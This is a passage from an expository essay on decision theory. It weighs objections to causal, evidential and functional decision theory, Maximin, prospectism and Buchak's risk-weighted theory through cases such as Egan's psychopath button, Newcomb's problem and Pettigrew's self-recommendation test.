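Refusing looks better in the first row and paying looks better in the second. A critic of EDT will say that the first row matters because the woman's payment has no influence on whether she has termites. A follower of EDT already knows that but denies that it settles what to do, so the first premise only restates the critic's own theory. Yudkowsky and Soares add that the tickle defence fails here, because the woman pays even if she knows her own mind perfectly. This supports the second premise, that EDT recommends paying, but not the first.

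Intuition is another possible ground for calling a recommendation bad. An intuition needs no theory behind it, so it can count against a theory without assuming that a rival is correct. But people's intuitions differ, and someone who has defended a theory for years may come to find its recommendations intuitive.

The best ground for counting a recommendation against a theory is a principle that the theory's own followers accept. For example, followers of CDT, EDT and FDT all agree that nobody should choose an option that is worse than another in every state if the states don't depend on the choice in any way. If a theory violated that principle, they could all reject the theory, whatever they think about Newcomb's problem.

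### Egan's psychopath button

Egan's best-known case, which he published in 2007, is aimed at CDT. A man can press a button that will kill all psychopaths. He would like them dead, unless he is one himself. He is confident that he isn't a psychopath, and also that only a psychopath would press the button. Schwarz, in *CDT for reflective agents (EDC, ch.3)*, gives the case these utilities:

| | He is a psychopath | He is not |
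|---|---|---|
| Press the button | −90 | 10 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

Pressing the button wouldn't turn him into a psychopath, so under CDT it seems he should rely on his present confidence that he is one. If that is 5%, pressing has an expected utility of (0.05 × −90) + (0.95 × 10) = 5, which is better than doing nothing. Yet if he presses, he should expect to die. According to *Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths* (2019), which defends CDT, cases like this have led philosophers to modify or reject the theory.

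The first premise rests on intuition here, but it doesn't simply restate EDT. Egan had been persuaded by the case for CDT and still thought that pressing the button was irrational.

Schwarz challenges the second premise by denying that CDT recommends pressing. As the man becomes inclined to press, he gets evidence that he is a psychopath, and a reasonable person takes that evidence into account before acting. Let *x* be his credence that he will press. If he thinks that psychopaths press and nobody else does, *x* is also his credence that he is a psychopath, and pressing has an expected utility of

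−90*x* + 10(1 − *x*) = 10 − 100*x*.

This is positive when *x* is below 0.1, so a man who expects to do nothing has a reason to press. It is negative when *x* is above 0.1, so a man who expects to press has a reason not to. The two options are equally good only when *x* is 0.1. Schwarz concludes that under CDT the man should be undecided, 90% inclined towards doing nothing and 10% towards pressing.

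Cantwell (2010), in *On an alleged counter-example to causal decision theory*, also thinks that the example fails as a counterexample to CDT. He argues that Egan judges the act using one description of the situation, while CDT evaluates it using another that is inconsistent with the first. But he accepts that CDT can recommend acts that look like mistakes as soon as one decides on them.

Arif Ahmed has argued that CDT is committed to pressing Egan's button after all. He compares that button, A, with an imagined button B, which also kills all psychopaths but costs a small fee to press and isn't especially attractive to them.

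1. If the choice is between B and doing nothing, the man should press B, since he is probably not a psychopath.
2. If the choice is between A and B, all psychopaths will die anyway, so CDT tells him to press A and save the fee.
3. A is therefore better than B, and B is better than doing nothing.
4. So A is better than doing nothing.

Schwarz replies that the value of pressing A differs from one choice to the next. When a man has to choose between A and B, he knows he will follow CDT and press A, so he becomes confident that he is a psychopath, and pressing A has an expected utility of −90. When he can do nothing instead, he is only 10% confident that he is a psychopath, and pressing A has an expected utility of 0. The last step of the argument compares the options as if his beliefs stayed the same. Schwarz's reply works provided that people revise their beliefs as they deliberate.

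Ahmed also asks how a man can be 90% confident that he will do nothing if he is indifferent between his two options, and whether he has given up control of what he does. Schwarz compares the man to someone who picks one of two equally good options and then knows which she will take, although she still doesn't prefer it. He also suggests that some process below conscious reasoning might settle what an undecided person does.

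That still leaves the man with a one-in-ten chance of pressing a button that will then almost certainly kill him. CDT no longer recommends pressing, but it doesn't count pressing as irrational either. Someone who is sure that it is irrational can still object, although her objection is weaker than Egan's. Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, argues that the case adds nothing to the debate, because anyone who doesn't reject CDT over Newcomb's problem has no reason to reject it over Egan's examples.

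Taking account of one's own inclinations protects CDT less in Death in Damascus. Death, who predicts people perfectly, will be waiting tomorrow in whichever city a woman chooses. She can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, which costs her $1,000, and she values survival at $1,000,000. If she expects to stay, CDT favours fleeing, and if she expects to flee, it favours staying. When she is 50.05% confident that she will stay, CDT values both options equally, at $499,500. That is the value they would have if she had about an even chance of surviving, but she knows that she will die.

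Yudkowsky and Soares now offer her a truly random coin for $1. If she lets it choose the city, Death can't predict the result, so she has a 50% chance of living. CDT also values using the coin at $499,500, minus the dollar, so she turns it down. They call this "wildly irrational". Their case against CDT is better here than in Newcomb's problem, because it uses the woman's own beliefs about her chances of survival without comparing her with anybody else. But those are her beliefs about what will happen given each choice, and followers of CDT deny that they should guide her. Schwarz (2018) says in *On Functional Decision Theory* that most causal decision theorists would not accept that CDT gets a similar case of Ahmed's wrong.

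### Leaving $1,000 in plain sight

When both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent and box B is full, followers of FDT leave the $1,000 that followers of CDT and EDT take. Schwarz objects that taking both boxes gets a person $1,000 more, whatever she sees in them.

Schwarz makes the same complaint using a version of blackmail with a smaller demand. Someone has learned a secret that would ruin you, and she will keep it if you pay her $1. She is extremely good at predicting who will pay, but she isn't perfect, so a follower of FDT could receive her demand. You know that nothing like this will happen again, so refusing won't discourage anyone else. FDT tells you to refuse and be ruined, because people who would refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz calls this advice insane, since it is already too late to avoid being blackmailed.

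He admits that this isn't much of an objection, because neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises. The verdict that CDT and EDT share here isn't neutral either, because their followers assume that a person should choose in light of what she now sees, and defenders of FDT reject that assumption.

Yudkowsky and Soares answered this objection in their paper before Schwarz published his critique. They point out that the transparent-box problem has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker. In both problems, a person receives something worth $1,000,000 if someone predicts that she will later give up $1,000. Yet many people think the hitchhiker should pay the driver and the box-taker should take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares say it is hard to trust intuitions that depend so much on how the story is told.

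This shows that people should treat the two cases alike, but it doesn't show which verdict they should change. Yudkowsky and Soares mention that refusing to pay the driver also means betraying someone who saved your life. If that is why we think the passenger should pay, a defender of CDT can say that the passenger has a moral reason to pay that doesn't apply to the boxes.

Yudkowsky and Soares also give three arguments for leaving the $1,000:

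- Precommitment: followers of CDT and EDT who knew about the game in advance would bind themselves to leave it. If it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it should be rational to act as if one had.
- Information: a rational person should never expect to be worse off for learning something. But a follower of EDT would pay for a blindfold so that she couldn't see what was in box B.
- Utility: followers of FDT almost always find box B full, and followers of the other theories almost always find it empty.

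The argument from precommitment assumes that an act must be rational if it was rational to make oneself do it, which Parfit denied in the case of the man who takes the drug. The argument from information works only against EDT, because a follower of CDT takes both boxes with or without a blindfold. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that the argument from utility gives the other two their force. They ask whether a parent who wanted a daughter to do well in life would have to hide textbooks on the "correct" theory from her if following it made people poorer.

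The parent is asking which theory it would be good for the daughter to follow, and Schwarz can agree that in some environments it would be FDT. He denies that this makes FDT's advice correct. He also thinks a better way to raise someone who resists blackmail is to change what she cares about. A proud woman who would rather be ruined than give in has a reason to refuse even according to CDT. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that a decision theory has to serve the aims people already have, and that someone who wants only to avoid ruin still needs advice.

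One reader of Schwarz's post quotes a defence of FDT by the LessWrong user dxu, who argues that a person who receives the blackmailer's demand shouldn't assume she is real. She might be a hypothetical version of herself, whose behaviour determines whether the real one gets blackmailed. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is real and that nothing he could do would make him hypothetical. His answer seems right unless the blackmailer simulates people, in which case even CDT can recommend refusing, just as it can recommend one-boxing.

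In Schwarz's most unusual case, a man is deciding whether to have children. He is certain that having them would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist. He has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably never have been born, so FDT tells him to have them. Followers of CDT in his position stay childless and have much better lives.

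This resembles the transparent boxes, with the father in place of the predictor and existence in place of the million. But the father wasn't predicting his son, and nothing about the son's character influenced whether he was born. Their choices are connected only because both men follow the same theory, so a defender of FDT can't say that the son exists because he is the kind of person who would have children.

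Schwarz doubts that anyone can say for certain what FDT recommends. An agent who follows it has to imagine that a mathematical function gives an output that it doesn't give. When mathematicians suppose something false in order to refute it, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions. By that reasoning, if FDT recommended taking both boxes, box B would be empty, and it would also contain a million dollars and a round square. Yudkowsky and Soares regard this as a technical problem, and point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about claims such as the twin prime conjecture without knowing whether they are true. But a follower of FDT may have to suppose something she knows to be false, which is harder.

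### Two sure gains

The case against Maximin relies on a principle that Maximin's followers accept. Pettigrew gives a version with two choices. First, you can take 1 unit of utility for certain, or a gamble that gives you 3 if it rains tomorrow and nothing if it doesn't. Then you can take another 1 for certain, or a gamble that gives you 3 if it stays dry and nothing if it rains. Maximin recommends the certain gain both times.

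| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Both sure gains | 2 | 2 |
| Sure gain, then gamble | 1 | 4 |
| Gamble, then sure gain | 4 | 1 |
| Both gambles | 3 | 3 |

The two gambles together pay 3 whatever the weather, while the two sure gains together pay only 2. Pettigrew says this doesn't beg the question against Maximin, because Maximin also forbids choosing an option that is worse in every state.

But Maximin forbids such an option within a single choice, and here the worse result comes from two choices. If a follower of Maximin could pick a row from the table, she would take both gambles. She would also take both when choosing one step at a time, if she knew what was coming and cared about her total. After the first gamble, her worst total would be 1 if she took the sure gain and 3 if she took the second gamble, so she would gamble again. Foreseeing this, she would take the first gamble too. So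 she ends up with 2 only if the second offer surprises her or she considers each choice on its own. The two tennis bets likewise cost her £1 only if she considers them separately.

Her defender can therefore say that her choice looks bad only in hindsight. An opponent can answer that people rarely know what choices they will face next, and that an expected utility maximiser who thinks rain and dry weather equally likely would have taken both gambles without needing a warning.

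Other exploitability arguments also use a series of choices. Suppose a man prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. Offered A or B, he takes B. He then pays a little to exchange B for C, and a little more to exchange C for A, which he could have had for nothing at the start.

Some philosophers reply that a different self makes each choice, so the series doesn't show whether any one of them is irrational. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, Schwarz argues that a person should treat her own future acts like somebody else's. Two prisoners who both defect end up worse off than if they had both cooperated, but he doesn't think this proves that either of them chose irrationally. The comparison won't persuade people who think that cooperating is rational for psychological twins.

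### Is a decision theory like a tool?

Pettigrew has his own objection to exploitability arguments. The argument against Maximin shows only how it performs in one kind of situation. People don't usually throw away a tool because it works badly in one situation, since it may work well enough in others to make up for that.

The objection is good if Maximin is only a method that people use. Someone with little time and no idea of the probabilities might do well with it over a lifetime, even if she sometimes gets 2 when she could have had 3. But a theory of rational choice is a stronger claim, because it covers whether each act in every problem is rational. If it is wrong about one act, it is false, however good its other advice is, just as a generalisation in mathematics is false if it has one counterexample.

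So the objection affects the argument from bad recommendations when our only evidence that the act was irrational is that the agent did badly, but not when we already know that the act was irrational. Sensible gambles can end badly too, so anyone rejecting Maximin because of one bad result must explain why this result is different. They can say that the loss was certain and that the agent could have avoided it, but they then rely on a principle about series of choices that defenders of separate selves reject.

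Pettigrew responds by considering a theory's results in all the situations a person might face, and using each theory's own standards to weigh the good results against the bad.

### Patching a theory

Even if philosophers agreed on a list of cases and on the rational act in each, a theory could pass the whole list and still be bad. Let Maximin+ be the rule of taking both gambles in Pettigrew's example and following Maximin everywhere else. It gives the right answer in the example, but if each prize of 3 becomes 2.9, the exception no longer applies and its followers go back to taking the sure gains. They end up with 2 when they could have had 2.9. One can write such a rule for any list, however long, by adding an exception for each case.

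Skalse considers a patch of this kind for his two boxes, called XDT+, which is theory X plus an instruction to take the opaque box in the X-problem. If X permits only the transparent box, followers of XDT+ get $1,000 more there than followers of X. But a version of the problem can also be built around XDT+. The added instruction doesn't cover that version, and followers of XDT+ can again do worse than followers of a rival theory.

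A method for constructing cases is therefore a harder test than a list of cases, because theories patched to pass the list also fail it. But every theory fails when the cases are constructed by Skalse's method. A useful requirement would cover cases that nobody has thought of yet and still allow some theories to pass.

### Competitiveness

Bales, Cohen and Handfield propose a requirement of this sort in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*. A person has incomplete preferences if, for some pair of outcomes, she doesn't prefer either one and doesn't regard them as equally good. Say you have no preference between a picnic and bowling, and then learn that the tram to the picnic costs ten cents more than you thought. If you had regarded the two as equally good, you would now have to go bowling. But many people would still have no preference, and Bales and colleagues see nothing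 irrational in that.

Standard expected utility theory can't advise such a person, because it represents outcomes by numbers, and two numbers are always either equal or unequal in a definite direction. Several theories try to fill the gap. Bales and colleagues say that any adequate one must satisfy this condition:

- An act is competitive if, in every state of the world, its outcome is no worse than the outcome of any alternative.
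- Competitiveness: if an act is competitive, it is rationally permissible.

"No worse" means that the agent doesn't prefer the alternative's outcome. The condition applies only when the probabilities of the states don't depend on what she does, so it can't settle Newcomb's problem, and followers of CDT and EDT can both accept it. Bales and colleagues also find a stronger principle plausible, Strong Competitiveness, which says that the agent must choose a competitive act if one is available. They rely only on the weaker principle, which limits what a theory may forbid.

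Even the weaker principle conflicts with Caspar Hare's theory of prospectism. Under prospectism, an act is permissible if and only if it has the highest expected utility on at least one coherent way of filling the gaps in a person's preferences.

In Hare's example, you have no preference between two items, A and B, and adding a dollar to either one wouldn't change that. Somebody tosses a coin to decide which item goes in the left box and which in the right. They toss again to decide which box gets a dollar, and you see them put it in the right box. You may take one box.

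| | A is in the right box | B is in the right box |
|---|---|---|
| Take the right box | A and $1 | B and $1 |
| Take the left box | B | A |

In each column you have no preference between the two outcomes, so taking the left box is competitive, and Competitiveness permits it. We can fill the gaps in your preferences by giving A a utility of *a*, B a utility of *b* and the dollar a utility of *d*. The right box then has an expected utility of (*a* + *b*)/2 + *d*, and the left box has (*a* + *b*)/2. The right box is better by *d* whatever *a* and *b* are, so prospectism forbids taking the left one.

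Prospectism would still violate Competitiveness if it made an exception for this example, because other items or a different sweetener would produce the same conflict. Competitiveness requires a theory to get every such case right.

Hare gives two arguments that you must take the right box. The first is that the dollar is a reason to take it and you know of no reason to take the left one. Bales and colleagues reply that you know taking the dollar means giving up an item you value, and that counting parts of an outcome separately can mislead. In their example, a charity offers you two boxes with vouchers for different clothes shops. It flips a coin. On heads, it puts voucher A in the right box and voucher B in the left, and on tails it does the reverse. It also adds a dollar to the right box and, on heads, a suit to both. You have no preference between the vouchers, except that you would like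 voucher B with a suit far more than anything involving voucher A. Only the left box can contain that combination. But if you list the parts separately, both boxes offer the same chances of each voucher and of a suit, so it seems you must take the right one because of the dollar.

Hare's second argument compares the example with a simpler game. One box contains A or B, depending on a coin toss, and you can take it with or without a dollar. You obviously have to take the dollar. As in the example, you have an even chance of getting A or B, either with the dollar or without it. If only the chances matter, you must take the dollar in the example too.

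Bales and colleagues answer that you must take the dollar in the simpler game because it makes you better off whichever item is in the box. That would still be true if A were there only when a die landed on six. But if the die decides what is in the right box of the two-box game, prospectism allows you to take the left box. A is then five times as likely to be in the left box as in the right, so the left box has the higher expected utility whenever *a* exceeds *b* by more than 1.5*d*. A small change in the odds can therefore remove the supposed obligation to take the dollar in the two-box game, which suggests that the simpler game was poor support for that obligation.

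Other philosophers agree with Hare about the two boxes. *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017) and *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson 2025) argue that a person must prefer one gamble to another if it gives her the same chances, but of outcomes she likes better. The left box offers an even chance of A or B, and the right box offers an even chance of A with a dollar or B with a dollar, so by this principle she must take the right box.

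Competitiveness also has an awkward consequence when we add a third box that contains the same item as the right box but no dollar. The right box is certainly better than the third. The third and left boxes each give you an even chance of A or B, so it is natural to call them equally good. The right box should then be better than the left one. In *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, Doody examines a closely related principle, that you shouldn't prefer one option to another that never does worse. He argues that any plausible theory that obeys this principle will violate transitivity, the requirement that someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefer X to Z.

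A person who violates transitivity can lose money through a series of trades. Bales and colleagues acknowledge that incomplete preferences already carry this risk. Someone might exchange A for B, pay ten cents for a slightly better B, and then exchange that for A, leaving her where she started but ten cents poorer. Bales and colleagues leave the problem for another occasion, but suggest that making plans and keeping to them might protect her.

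## Asking a theory whether it would choose itself

People don't know in advance which problems they will face, so weighing a theory's good results in some problems against its bad results in others is itself a choice under uncertainty. Pettigrew therefore proposes using the theory under test to weigh them, since using a rival theory would beg the question. He calls a theory self-recommending if it permits someone choosing among decision theories to choose it, and self-undermining if it forbids this.

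The blog post *Self-recommending decision theories* (2022) raises the objection against Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory. Pettigrew developed it in his 2023 draft, and Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek extended it and changed some of the results in *Choosing How to Choose* (2025). They compare a self-undermining theory to Lewis's case of the magazine *Consumer Bulletin* telling its readers to buy *Consumer Reports* instead, after which nobody could fully trust *Consumer Bulletin*'s advice.

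### The higher-order problem

To test a theory in this way, one sets up a second decision problem whose options are decision theories.

1. List the ordinary problems a person might face, with a probability for each.
2. Combine each problem with each possible state of the world. These combinations are the states of the higher-order problem.
3. Work out which option a follower of each theory would take in each ordinary problem. If a theory permits several, the higher-order state must also settle which one she takes.
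4. Score each theory in each higher-order state by the utility of the option its follower takes there.
5. Apply the theory under test to the resulting table and see whether it permits choosing itself.

In an example from the 2025 paper, an investor leaves instructions with her stockbroker. There is an 11% chance that the broker will have to choose between two investments. Safe pays a guaranteed £1 million. Risky pays nothing if a particular company goes bust, which has a 1 in 11 chance of happening, and £5 million otherwise. If the choice doesn't arise, she receives £1 million.

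| Her instruction | Choice arises, company goes bust (1%) | Choice arises, company survives (10%) | No choice arises (89%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy Safe | £1 million | £1 million | £1 million |
| Buy Risky | £0 | £5 million | £1 million |

Suppose that £1 million has a utility of 1 for her and £5 million a utility of 2. If she maximises expected utility and makes the choice herself, Risky is worth (10/11) × 2, or about 1.82, and Safe is worth 1. When she writes her instructions, "buy Risky" is worth (0.1 × 2) + (0.89 × 1) = 1.09, and "buy Safe" is worth 1. Risky is still ahead, but its lead falls from 0.82 to 0.09 because there is only an 11% chance that the choice will arise.

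The same reasoning shows that expected utility theory always passes. The expected utility of following a theory is the average of its follower's expected utility in each problem, weighted by the chance of facing that problem. A person who maximises expected utility takes the best option in each problem by this standard, so no other way of choosing can have a higher average, and any that has a chance of leading her to a worse option has a lower one. Pettigrew and colleagues prove that this holds even if she learns something about the world from which problem she faces, as long as she updates her probabilities before choosing. The proof assumes that the states don't depend on what she chooses, so it doesn't cover Newcomb's problem.

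### Why risk-weighted theory fails

Under Buchak's theory, a person evaluates an option by starting with its worst outcome and adding each possible improvement multiplied by *r*(*p*). Here *p* is the probability of doing at least that well, and *r* is a function that represents her attitude to risk. Setting *r*(*p*) = *p* gives expected utility theory, and *r*(*p*) = *p*² makes her cautious.

Suppose the investor follows this theory with *r*(*p*) = *p*². If she makes the choice herself, Risky is worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, so she prefers it to Safe. When she writes her instructions, "buy Risky" gives her a 99% chance of at least 1 and a 10% chance of 2, so it is worth 0.99² + 0.1² = 0.9901. "Buy Safe" is worth 1. She therefore tells her broker to buy Safe, although she would buy Risky herself.

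Her two possible instructions correspond to one of the two pairs of gambles in the Allais preferences. Replacing the £1 million in the last column with £0 gives the other pair, and with those payoffs she would tell the broker to buy Risky. So one version of the example counts against any theory that permits the Allais preferences, whichever investment the theory favours on the day. If the theory ranks the two investments equally, Pettigrew and colleagues break the tie by adding £1 to each of Risky's payoffs.

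They show that any violation of the Independence Axiom produces such a case. The axiom concerns mixing each of two gambles with the same third gamble, and here the mixing comes from her uncertainty about whether she will face the choice.

A defender of Buchak's theory already rejects the axiom, so she may not be persuaded. She can reply that her theory evaluates the whole range of things that might happen to a person, and that learning that the choice has arisen changes that range, which gives the investor a reason to change her mind. But the investor could foresee this change when she wrote her instructions, and she would have paid to prevent it. People sometimes have good reason to bind themselves in advance, as Ulysses did before he heard the Sirens, because they expect temptation to distort their judgement, but the investor expects no such distortion.

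### How often it fails

In the 2023 draft, Pettigrew calculated how followers of Buchak's theory would rate one another's attitudes to risk. He supposed that a person will choose between two options in a world with two possible states, that she considers all such choices equally likely, and that the first state has a probability of 0.3. If her risk function is *p*², she would prefer any exponent between about 1.2 and 2 to her own. She would like to be less cautious, but she wouldn't switch to expected utility theory, which has an exponent of 1. A risk-seeker with an exponent of 0.5 would prefer any exponent up to about 1.1, including that of expected utility theory.

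The preferred change is sometimes away from expected utility theory. A person with an exponent of 2 can prefer an exponent of 2.1 if she knows only that someone will offer her a bet at an unknown price.

The 2025 paper repeats the calculation for nine probabilities, a range of exponents from 0.5 to 2 (excluding 1), and 25 ways of spreading one's confidence over the possible utilities. Buchak's theory undermines itself in every case tested. Pettigrew and colleagues have no general proof, and the result can't hold for every kind of uncertainty, because someone who is sure which problem she will face will always approve of what her theory recommends for it.

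A theory can also be exploitable without undermining itself. A lecture handout from the University of Oxford (2025) describes a very cautious follower of Buchak's theory, with *r*(*p*) = *p*³, who declines every bet in two series. In the first series, this leaves her worse off for certain than she could have been. In the second, she twice declines an even chance of gaining 2 or losing 1. When she compares the combinations of accepting and declining open to her, she still prefers to decline everything because, for her, avoiding the risks in the second series makes up for the sure loss in the first.

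### Ways to defend a self-undermining theory

A follower of Buchak's theory could say that it covers only ordinary choices, not choices between theories. But the investor's instructions are an ordinary gamble, and the theory's advocates offer it as advice for any choice with probabilities and utilities.

The investor could instead revise her beliefs in an unusual way. If learning that the choice had arisen raised her confidence that the company would go bust from 9% to more than about 29%, she would buy Safe herself, as she instructed her broker to do. She can consistently reject some standard arguments for the usual way of updating, because they assume expected utility theory. But the fact that the choice has arisen is not evidence about the company, and she would be raising her confidence just to make her choices agree. Pettigrew and colleagues consider this a significant drawback.

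A third possibility is for the investor to make a single plan covering every problem she might face and stick to it, as McClennen's resolute chooser does. She would then buy Safe on the day. This changes Buchak's theory, which tells her to buy Risky at that point. It also makes her choice depend on what she would have received if the choice had never arisen. She would buy Safe if that was £1 million and Risky if it was nothing, although that outcome is no longer possible.

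### Sets of probabilities

Some philosophers think that a person with little evidence shouldn't settle on one probability for each state. They represent her beliefs by a set of probability functions, and there are several theories about how she should choose:

- Γ-Maximin: choose the option whose lowest expected utility, according to any function in the set, is highest.
- E-Admissibility: an option is permissible if at least one function in the set gives it the highest expected utility.
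- Maximality: an option is impermissible only if every function in the set favours the same alternative over it.

Pettigrew and colleagues test Γ-Maximin with a version of a problem Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Somebody draws one ball. A woman will choose either between A and B or between C and D, and each pound is worth one unit of utility to her.

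| | Red | Black | Yellow | Lowest expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £10 | £0 | £0 | £3.33 |
| B | £1 | £11 | £1 | £1.00 |
| C | £11 | £1 | £11 | £4.33 |
| D | £0 | £10 | £10 | £6.67 |

Under Γ-Maximin, she should take A from the first pair and D from the second. If a fair coin will determine which pair she faces, planning to take A or D gives her an average of £5 whatever the colour of the ball, while planning to take B or C gives her £6. Under Γ-Maximin, she should therefore plan on B and C, so the theory undermines itself.

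In the 2023 draft, Pettigrew reached the same verdict about E-Admissibility, Maximality and nearly all the other theories for sets of probabilities that he considered. The exception tells people to maximise expected utility using the midpoint of their range of probabilities, so it is a form of expected utility theory. The 2025 paper no longer says that E-Admissibility and Maximality straightforwardly undermine themselves.

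The verdict changed because the two versions score different things when a theory permits several options. The draft scored each theory together with a tie-breaker, such as always taking the first option if both are permissible. Someone who breaks ties like this ignores her probabilities whenever the theory leaves the choice to her. In the cases Pettigrew examined, every probability function in her set then assigned a higher expected utility to following the midpoint theory. The 2025 paper starts by considering every way to pick among the permitted options, and finds that E-Admissibility and Maximality permit some of these ways.

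In a variation on one of the paper's examples, a woman's set contains two probabilities of rain, 40% and 60%. A fair coin determines whether she is offered a bet that pays £20 if it stays dry or one that pays £20 if it rains. She can then take the bet or £10 for certain. E-Admissibility permits either option, whichever bet she is offered.

| Her plan | Average if rain is 40% likely | Average if rain is 60% likely |
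|---|---|---|
| Bet on dry weather, but not on rain | £11 | £9 |
| Bet on rain, but not on dry weather | £9 | £11 |
| Never bet | £10 | £10 |
| Always bet | £10 | £10 |
| Toss a coin to decide whether to bet | £10 | £10 |

The first plan is best if rain is 40% likely, and the second is best if it is 60% likely. The other three plans aren't best in either case, so E-Admissibility forbids them, although it permits each of the choices in them when considered separately. So she has to plan as if she had settled on one of the two probabilities.

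Maximality permits all five plans, since no alternative is better than £10 on both probabilities of rain. Pettigrew and colleagues prove that maximality permits only plans that maximise expected utility for some probability function if she has a precise probability for each problem she might face and is certain that the best options won't tie, whatever probabilities one uses to compare them. The example doesn't meet the second condition, because the options tie if rain is 50% likely.

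The draft's objection therefore still applies to a follower of E-Admissibility who picks at random among the options it permits, or who doesn't know which one she will take but has precise probabilities about that. Under the two conditions above, it applies to followers of Maximality too. Defenders of these theories can reply that people shouldn't pick at random, because coordinating one's choices across different problems is valuable. But the woman will face only one of the two choices, and it is hard to see what she gains by coordinating it with a choice she never makes. Pettigrew and colleagues also ask how much E-Admissibility then differs from the view that evidence permits several precise probabilities and a person may adopt any of them.

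### Passing too easily

A rule that permits every option passes the test, because it permits choosing any theory, including itself. Pettigrew and colleagues therefore treat passing the test only as a necessary condition.

Maximin passes almost as easily. Pettigrew supposes in the draft that utilities run from 0 to 1 and that a person might have to choose between two options that both give her 0. Every theory then has a worst outcome of 0, so Maximin permits her to choose any of them, including Maximin itself. The two sure gains that count against Maximin in an exploitability argument don't count against it here, because the higher-order problem covers only one choice at a time. Pettigrew adds a clause forbidding any option that another dominates, and the amended rule also passes. A theory could dominate the amended rule overall only by picking an option that dominates the rule's pick in some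 problem, and the clause rules that out.

Even a permissive theory can forbid choosing itself. Global Dominance forbids an option only if the option's highest expected utility is below another option's lowest, but for some sets of probabilities it still forbids choosing Global Dominance itself.

A theory that isn't permissive can also pass for a bad reason. Alphabetical decision theory always picks a single option, the one whose name comes first alphabetically. A follower choosing among the alphabetical, causal, evidential and functional theories would therefore choose her own. Requiring a theory's advice to depend only on probabilities and utilities would exclude it, but the test doesn't include that requirement.

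### When using the correct theory has bad effects

Pettigrew also argues directly that no self-undermining theory can be correct. Such a theory implies that using it is impermissible, so if it were correct, using it would be impermissible. But it could surely never be irrational to use a theory that always gives the right advice, so the theory can't be correct.

He considers the objection that a correct theory might be too complicated for anyone to use, and sets it aside by assuming that people follow their theories without effort or error. A better objection is that using a theory can have effects even when people use it perfectly. The mind reader, for example, pays only people she expects to follow EDT. If CDT is correct, a woman who hears about the offer in time should still turn herself into a follower of EDT. She would do so for the money, and the offer gives her no reason to think CDT's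 advice about other choices is wrong. Parfit's man who takes the drug is in a similar position. So the general claim that it can't be irrational to use the correct theory is false, or at least depends on Parfit being wrong.

The 2025 paper has a narrower version that avoids this objection. It suggests that the correct theory shouldn't forbid its own use when a person's way of choosing has no causal or evidential effect on which problems she will face or on what her options in them are worth. The investor's case meets this condition, because her attitude to risk doesn't influence the company or the chance that the choice will arise. The mind reader's offer and Newcomb's problem don't meet it.

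With this restriction the argument is much stronger, but it can no longer help decide between CDT, EDT and FDT in the problems where they disagree. In the 2023 draft, Pettigrew left the causal and evidential versions of expected utility theory for future work. Even without the restriction, the test wouldn't settle Newcomb's problem once the predictor has left. A follower of CDT who chooses a decision rule at that point will keep CDT, reasoning that a two-boxing rule gets her $1,000 more whatever is in box B, and a follower of EDT will keep EDT, reasoning that a one-boxing rule is better news.

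### Son of CDT

Before the prediction, followers of CDT want to become one-boxers. Suppose a woman who follows CDT learns on Monday that a predictor will examine her on Tuesday and offer her Newcomb's two boxes on Wednesday. On Monday she can take a pill that will make her one-box. Because taking it will cause the predictor to expect one-boxing, the pill is worth up to $979,000 to her by CDT's own standard.

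A woman who expects many such predictors could make a more general change on Monday by adopting whatever rule will have the best effects from then on. People who discuss the design of AI systems call the resulting agent "son of CDT". It differs from a follower of FDT. If another predictor examined her on Sunday, nothing she does on Monday can affect what he put in his box, so she has no reason to give up the extra $1,000 in his game.

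| When the predictor examined her | CDT | Son of CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday, before the change | takes both boxes | takes both boxes | takes one box |
| Tuesday, after the change | takes both boxes | takes one box | takes one box |

The prisoner's dilemma works in the same way. If somebody will copy her on Tuesday, the copy will have her new rule, so on Monday she chooses a rule that makes both of them cooperate. But changing herself has no effect on a twin who already exists and can't observe her, so under her new rule she defects against that twin. Son of CDT's behavior therefore depends on the day of the change, and two people who changed a week apart could treat the same predictor differently. That would be strange in an account of rational choice, but a follower of CDT doesn't mean son of CDT as one, since she wants the new rule only for its effects.

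CDT doesn't contradict itself by advising its followers to abandon it, though a critic may still think that the advice refutes the theory. The woman's options on Monday differ from her options on Wednesday, and CDT evaluates each by its effects. By that standard, taking the pill is rational, but one-boxing on Wednesday is not, because it can no longer affect the prediction. In Lewis's example, *Consumer Bulletin* rates itself unacceptable as a source of advice. Suppose instead that burglars targeted its subscribers. The magazine could then tell people to cancel their subscriptions without admitting that any of its reviews were wrong.

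If a theory could be refuted just because it advises its followers to change, FDT would be refuted too. A follower of FDT who expects to meet the mind reader should turn herself into a follower of EDT if she can do so before the mind reader examines her. A defender of FDT will answer that the mind reader's offer is unfair and Newcomb's problem isn't, so only followers of CDT have to change themselves to do well in a fair problem. This difference is a reason to prefer FDT for anyone who wants a theory that people can both believe and live by, but it doesn't show that CDT is wrong about the choice on Wednesday.
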